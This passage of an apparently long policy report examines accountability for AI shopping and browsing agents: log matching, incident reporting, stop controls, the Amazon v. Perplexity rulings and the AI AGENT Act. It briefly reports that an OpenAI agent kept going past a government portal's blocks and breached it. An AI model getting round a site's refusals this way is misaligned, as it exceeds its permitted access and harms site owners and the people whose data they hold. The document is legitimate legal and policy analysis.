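The first row of the table does not fully support Staufer and colleagues' conclusion that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature". The researchers did not test the agents, and an agent may identify itself as AI even if its developer doesn't say that it does. The count of agents that sign their requests is also out of date, since Amazon and others have started signing them.

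Developers were not very responsive either. Staufer and colleagues gave them four weeks to correct their entries, and 23% replied in some form. Only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. A small shop asking a developer about an agent's order might not get a better response.

### Matching two sets of logs

The shop could send the developer the time and page address of the disputed order and ask which session it came from. But if the developer's agents place three orders a second at the shop, and the two companies' clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction, about 12 orders would fall within that four-second window. If the agent sent a random number with each request and both companies recorded it, they could use it to find the right order.

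Both companies would also have to keep their logs long enough. If Services Australia had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have had no logs to compare when OpenAI documented the breach on day 54.

Companies can already compare logs after an incident if they choose to cooperate. A pending US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require agents to keep auditable records in real time. It covers agents that enter large platforms through a separate interface, and would have the US standards agency NIST identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and actions. Agents that control the user's own browser are the hardest to distinguish from people in a site's logs, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address them.

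Matching logs puts users' privacy at some risk, because the developer's records may show everything a user asked for and every site her agent visited. The developer could reduce this risk by telling the shop only that its agent placed the order and what quantity the user had requested. But if the agent runs on her own device, the developer may not have a record of its page requests, and creating one would mean collecting her browsing history.

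### A contact for complaints

Publishing a contact address is the easiest remedy and reveals the least information. A site could report a request number and a time without naming the customer. The address helps only if someone reads the messages and has the authority to act. Services Australia already had such an inbox, but its staff checked it once a day and took the portal offline only five days after the email arrived.

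Of the 30 agents in the Index, 18 had a programme for reporting security flaws. These programmes suit a researcher who finds a fault in the product, but a shop with a disputed order has no security flaw to report. A dedicated contact for complaints about an agent's behaviour is still largely an idea. Pattison and colleagues propose that agents declare their identity and purpose, and that platforms disclose how they treat agents. Each side could publish a contact at the same time.

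### A duty to report incidents

AI developers can still decide whether to report a breach to affected organisations in Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce that duty in a bill next year, along with a regulator that can impose penalties.

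The details of Australia's reporting requirement are not settled. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report incidents immediately, but Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the deadline is unclear. The Head Topics article also says companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason to look for incidents rather than avoid learning about them. In the United States, a bill introduced alongside the AI AGENT Act would create only a voluntary reporting system.

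OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Early reports can be wrong, and reporting every suspicion could make the serious ones easier to miss. But while OpenAI investigated, anyone else who found the flaw in the portal could still exploit it. A short message in August, giving the page and the hour of the breach, would have let Services Australia close the portal and search its logs. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident.

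With a 48-hour deadline, the Medicare email would have arrived about 27 days earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, but monitoring could shorten that part of the delay. KBC reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, which allowed it to warn the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours.

Monitoring also creates the greatest conflict between a reporting duty and privacy. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of data for incidents. Searching test runs exposes little private information, but searching customers' sessions the same way would cover their purchases, medical appointments and private messages. A developer could have software watch only for particular actions, such as repeated attempts to get past a refusal, and have staff read only the sessions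 it flags. The developer could normally report an incident without naming the user.

### Letting a site stop an agent

A site can already end a session, suspend an account or block an address. But these measures also shut out the customer, or other people at the same address, and the agent may come back by another route. The stop controls that Staufer and colleagues counted are for users, not sites. On some business platforms, the operator can't stop one agent without stopping all of its agents.

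Refusing an agent's requests again may not be enough to stop it. Australia's prime minister said the portal had returned blocks "telling the AI agent, 'no'", and the agent found a way around them. To stop an agent reliably, the website would therefore have to send a stop request to the developer, whose software could end the session regardless of what the model did next. Developers could set this up using the agent IDs that researchers have proposed, but only for agents that carry them.

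Under the AI AGENT Act, a platform could revoke a registered agent's access in appropriate cases. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could also remove the agent's provider from its register. Platforms would have to report refusals to the commission, which could review them. Without this review, a shop could claim a security problem to keep out an agent that compares its prices with a rival's.

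The ID needed to stop an agent could also help sites track its user. If an agent showed the same ID everywhere, sites could combine their records of the user's visits. A new ID for each session would prevent that, but a site that stopped a misbehaving agent would not recognise it in the next session. The developer would have to link the sessions and keep the agent away, so the site would again depend on the developer's records and willingness to act.

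## Legal conflicts between agents and site owners

Even when a shop knows which customer sent an agent, it may not want the agent on its site. The legal question is whether someone who is allowed to use a site can also send an agent there against the owner's wishes. US courts have mostly dealt with simpler programs, such as scrapers. The main case about an AI agent is Amazon's suit against Perplexity over the shopping assistant in its Comet browser.

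### Earlier cases on unwanted software

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main US anti-hacking law, and it also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a company like Amazon has to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information that way, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The Act leaves unclear whose authorisation counts when a user agrees to the access and the site owner objects.

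In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for the site owner. Power Ventures ran a site that brought people's social media accounts together, and it used Facebook members' accounts with their permission. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses. The court held that the members' permission was not enough once Facebook had objected. It compared Power Ventures to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which may throw him out despite the friend's permission.

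Courts have since read the Act more narrowly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use that database and his motive did not matter. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that scraping public profiles was probably not access "without authorization". But a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

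Site owners have also sued for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, such as a server. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge, which collected auction listings, was sending eBay about 100,000 requests a day. That was at most about 1.5% of eBay's traffic, but the judge barred the company from continuing, partly because others might copy it and overload the site. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's supreme court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass because they had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers. A site owner in California would therefore find it hard to win a trespass claim against an agent that opens about as many pages as its user would.

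### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity in late 2024 to stop using agents in its store. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. Amazon had told the company before the release that its AI products were not welcome. Perplexity declined to give the assistant its own user-agent string, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon tried other technical blocks, sent a formal demand on 31 October 2025, and sued on 4 November under the CFAA and California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

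On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until the case is decided. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Comet from those accounts and told Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*. It never took effect because of stays during Perplexity's appeal, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

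The key analogy came up again when judges heard the appeal in June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that a user might be giving her key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers, and remarked that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", Stockopedia reports. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, which the CFAA requires.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case back to Judge Chesney. It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not need to decide whose permission counted. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for agents entering their systems (Davis, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*). The court refused on 10 September.

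### Whose machine contacted Amazon

The ruling depended on how Comet works on a user's computer:

1. The user tells the assistant to find a product.
2. The browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as where to click.
5. The assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which then sends the next request to Amazon.

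Amazon argued that the agent existed on Perplexity's system and did the sending and receiving, even if the traffic passed through the user's computer (MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025)). The judges disagreed because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes their conclusion that receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not "by themselves" mean Perplexity had gained entry.

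The court also called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which can mean an individual or a company but not software. The assistant itself therefore cannot count as having accessed Amazon in Perplexity's place, but this leaves open whether it is the user's tool or Perplexity's. The user gives it a task, but Perplexity's servers determine what it clicks. The court treated the user as the one who had accessed Amazon mainly because the requests came from her browser.

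That reasoning is open to doubt. If a support technician remotely controls a customer's computer and orders something through her Amazon account, every request comes from her machine, but most people would say the technician used the account. The court left such cases open, declining to decide whether Perplexity might have "accessed" Amazon if it had more control over the assistant.

The court's other reason was the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and if Perplexity had broken it, users might be liable for conspiracy or for aiding the crime merely because they had asked an assistant to shop for them. This reason depends less on Comet's design, because the same concern would arise if the assistant ran on Perplexity's servers.

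This ruling did not overturn *Power Ventures*. The Ninth Circuit distinguished that case because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook, and because the 2016 court had assumed access and focused on authorisation. The new ruling is closer to a 2022 case in which a California court found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it passively collected data those servers had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant does more than that extension, but in neither case did the developer's servers contact the site.

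The court also thought the injunction would do more harm than good. Amazon had claimed that the assistant might not find customers the best product or price, but the judges considered this weak evidence of harm. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

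### What the ruling leaves open

The court ruled only on access under the two anti-hacking laws, based on the evidence it had. It left open claims in contract and tort (civil wrongs such as trespass), and confirmed in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its users through its terms of service. The result could also differ for agents built differently.

| Agent | Whose machine contacts the site | After the August ruling |
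|---|---|---|
| Assistant in a browser on the user's computer | The user's | The user accesses the site, unless the developer has enough control to count as entering it too |
| Browser on the developer's servers | The developer's | Undecided, but the court's main reason no longer protects the developer |
| Agent that starts a task without a specific instruction | Either | Undecided, and the user is harder to treat as the one acting |
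| Agent tested by the developer's staff | Usually the developer's | Undecided, but the developer's own staff are the users |

Wilson Sonsini advises developers not to connect their own servers directly to the sites their agents use. Following that advice could make agents less transparent, because requests from a customer's own browser are the hardest to sign. OpenAI's signed cloud browser contacts sites from OpenAI's servers, so it may have less protection under the CFAA than an assistant that does not identify itself. Lawmakers should consider this incentive, which the court had no reason to consider because it was interpreting an anti-hacking law.

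In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue the users instead after the ruling. He compares the case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), which Ticketmaster won. The facts of that case are unclear, but as Goldman reads them, ticket brokers used RMG's software to buy up scarce tickets. RMG also helped the brokers avoid blocks by sending their requests through many IP addresses. Goldman suggests that courts may treat a developer as the one acting if it does enough to help its users.

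### The amended complaint

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says Perplexity told the court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The new complaint relies more on contract law.

Eslinger (2026) reported for Law360 that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. An employee who tries out Comet on Amazon may be a user under the August ruling while also acting for Perplexity. The company could then be liable for that visit even if it is not liable for its customers' visits.

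Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had since dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The mobile assistant may work differently from the desktop version, which could explain the decision. If Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon when someone used the assistant on a phone, the main reason for the August ruling would not apply. The decision does not establish that Amazon's remaining claims are true.

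The evening before it filed the new complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon told users that an unauthorised agent's access violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse uses what people share but cannot see their passwords or payment methods. Most of the Muse traffic that DataDome sampled came from cloud servers, so Meta would find it harder than Perplexity to argue that only the user's computer had contacted Amazon.

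### The case for letting agents in

Pattison and colleagues base their case for admitting users' agents on three principles: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction.

Delegation means a person may have an agent do what she is entitled to do herself. Perplexity similarly argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions (Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). Delegation matters most to people who find a site hard to use, such as a blind customer at an inaccessible checkout. It also makes comparison shopping easier, since few people have time to check the price of dog food at 20 shops.

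But delegating access to an agent is more convincing as a default than as an absolute right, partly because some permissions are personal. A gym doesn't have to admit a member's friend, and a ticket seller that limits customers to four tickets each does so to spread them among more people. Agents can also get around limits that depend on human patience. If 10,000 people each ask an agent to check for a cancelled restaurant booking every minute, the restaurant receives 10,000 requests a minute, even though each person was entitled to look.

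Transparency would require disclosure from both agents and platforms. A developer has little reason to identify its agent if a site uses the information only to block the agent, as Amazon wanted to do with Comet's user-agent string. Sites could also use the information to show agents higher prices or worse search results.

Proportional restriction would limit that risk by requiring a site to match its restrictions to the harm it wants to prevent. A shop worried about mistaken orders could ask the customer to confirm each payment, and one worried about server load could cap the number of pages per hour. Neither would need to ban agents. But it is hard to decide who should judge whether a restriction is proportionate. A court can do so years later, after both sides have paid legal fees, but a small shop needs to know right away whether it may block an agent.

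The three principles depend on one another. An honest agent is worse off for identifying itself if restrictions are not proportional, and a site cannot apply narrower restrictions to the right visitors without transparency.

### The site owners' case

Security is the main concern in Amazon (2025), the letter Amazon sent to Perplexity before suing. Amazon complained that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping the data secure. If an agent leaks a password or obeys instructions hidden in a page, the shop may have to investigate the orders and refund the customer, even though it did not choose the agent and may never have heard of its developer. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing, but it was judging the evidence for an urgent order, not whether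 agents are safe in general.

The evidence of cost is weaker. Amazon proved a loss of over $5,000, enough to meet the CFAA's threshold, but this included staff time spent building tools to detect and block Comet. The loss does not show that serving Comet would have been expensive. An agent that opens hundreds of pages to compare products would be stronger evidence, especially if many customers used one.

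Amazon also stands to lose advertising income, because sellers pay for prominent positions in its search results and an agent can ignore them. SiliconANGLE suggests that tens of billions of dollars could be at stake. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in who guides the customer. Amazon's assistant Rufus is allowed to use the store, but ChatGPT is not (ABC Color, *Un juez prohíbe temporalmente a la IA de Perplexity realizar compras*, 2026).

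Shops do lose advertising income to agents, but this is a poor reason to give them a legal right to exclude agents, because customers have never had a duty to look at advertisements. A shop can recover the money by raising prices or charging sellers more. Customers who were happy to ignore the ads and benefit from lower prices may dislike this, so an agent's user may be passing some of the cost on to them.

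Site owners can also argue from ownership. Amazon paid for its servers and built the store, and an owner can usually exclude visitors without proving that they would cause damage. Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says should respect a business's decision not to take part. Since 2021, California has required delivery platforms to have an agreement with a restaurant before taking orders for it. The comparison fits an agent whose developer advertises shopping at Amazon as part of the service. It fits less well when a customer with an Amazon account asks a general-purpose assistant to reorder dog food, because that is more like sending a friend to the shop.

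The ownership argument is simpler to apply than proportional restriction, and under it a small business doesn't have to justify itself to a large AI company. If one restaurant refuses agents, its customers can phone or eat elsewhere, but a dominant platform that refuses them can deny a rival's agent much of the market. The site owner's size is therefore a good reason to treat some refusals differently.

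### Agents, browsers and ad blockers

Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit its agent acts no differently from a person using a web browser. Others compare agents with ad blockers, which also change what a person sees on a site without the owner's permission. Both comparisons are only partly accurate.

| | Ordinary browser | Ad blocker | Assistant in the user's browser |
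|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next click? | The user | The user | The developer's model, following the user's request |
| Does the developer need to receive the page? | No | No | Yes, as a screenshot or page code |
| Does a person see the ads? | Usually | No | Often not |
| Can it spend money without a click from the user? | No | No | Yes, if it has permission |

Amazon loses an audience for its ads when someone sends an agent to its site, just as it does when someone uses an ad blocker. It would be inconsistent to allow ad blockers and forbid agents for that reason alone.

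Neither comparison answers the security objection. A browser shows a customer her order history, while Comet's assistant may send a picture of it to Perplexity. An agent can also order too much of a product by mistake, which an ad blocker cannot do. A site therefore has a better reason to ask for confirmation when an agent makes a purchase than when a customer uses an ad blocker.

The browser comparison is strongest when the assistant only reads. If it reads a public timetable aloud to its user, the railway serves the same page to the same computer as it would without the assistant. The comparison weakens once the assistant logs in and pays, and it fails for an agent that visits from its developer's servers while the user is asleep.

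### The AI AGENT Act

Congress could settle some of these questions by passing the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit's ruling. The bill concerns agents that use large platforms through a separate interface, so it would not apply to a neighbourhood restaurant's website.

Agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Their agents' audit records could help a user show whether her agent had followed her instructions. The FTC could review platforms' refusals of agents, which would give proportional restriction a public body to decide whether a refusal was justified. It has no such body under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

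The bill would probably not have resolved the dispute over Comet even if it had been in force, because it does not address agents that control the user's own browser. Amazon could offer registered agents an interface and still try to keep unregistered assistants off its ordinary pages.

Developers could object to the bill because registration and record-keeping, though easy for Google or OpenAI, would burden someone who has written an agent for a few hundred users. Platforms could object that they would have to build and maintain access for competitors and explain each refusal to a regulator. The bill's effect would depend heavily on how quickly the FTC reviewed refusals, since a start-up whose agent cannot use the largest online shops may not survive a long wait.

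### Access rights in the EU

Under European law, contract terms have given site owners considerable control. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), PR Aviation, which ran a flight comparison site, had taken data from Ryanair's website after ticking a box to accept terms that banned this. The EU's highest court held that the Database Directive, which guarantees some rights to users of protected databases, does not prevent the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract. National law may still limit such terms.

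Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2018 that offering the ad blocker Adblock Plus was not unfair competition, despite the publisher Axel Springer's objection that it destroyed advertising income. The same court revived a separate copyright claim in 2025, so the legality of ad blockers in Germany is not fully settled.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers some platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, lets a user authorise another company to obtain her data continuously and in real time. An agent might use this right to read her order history, but the right does not extend to placing orders.

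Banks have a broader duty under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015. They must let licensed companies read a customer's payment account and start payments from it if the customer has agreed. These companies must identify themselves to the bank. The bank may refuse access on objective grounds related to fraud or unauthorised use, but must report the refusal to the regulator. The arrangement resembles what Pattison and colleagues want for agents, although it relies on licensing and supervision that would be excessive for an assistant that does routine shopping.
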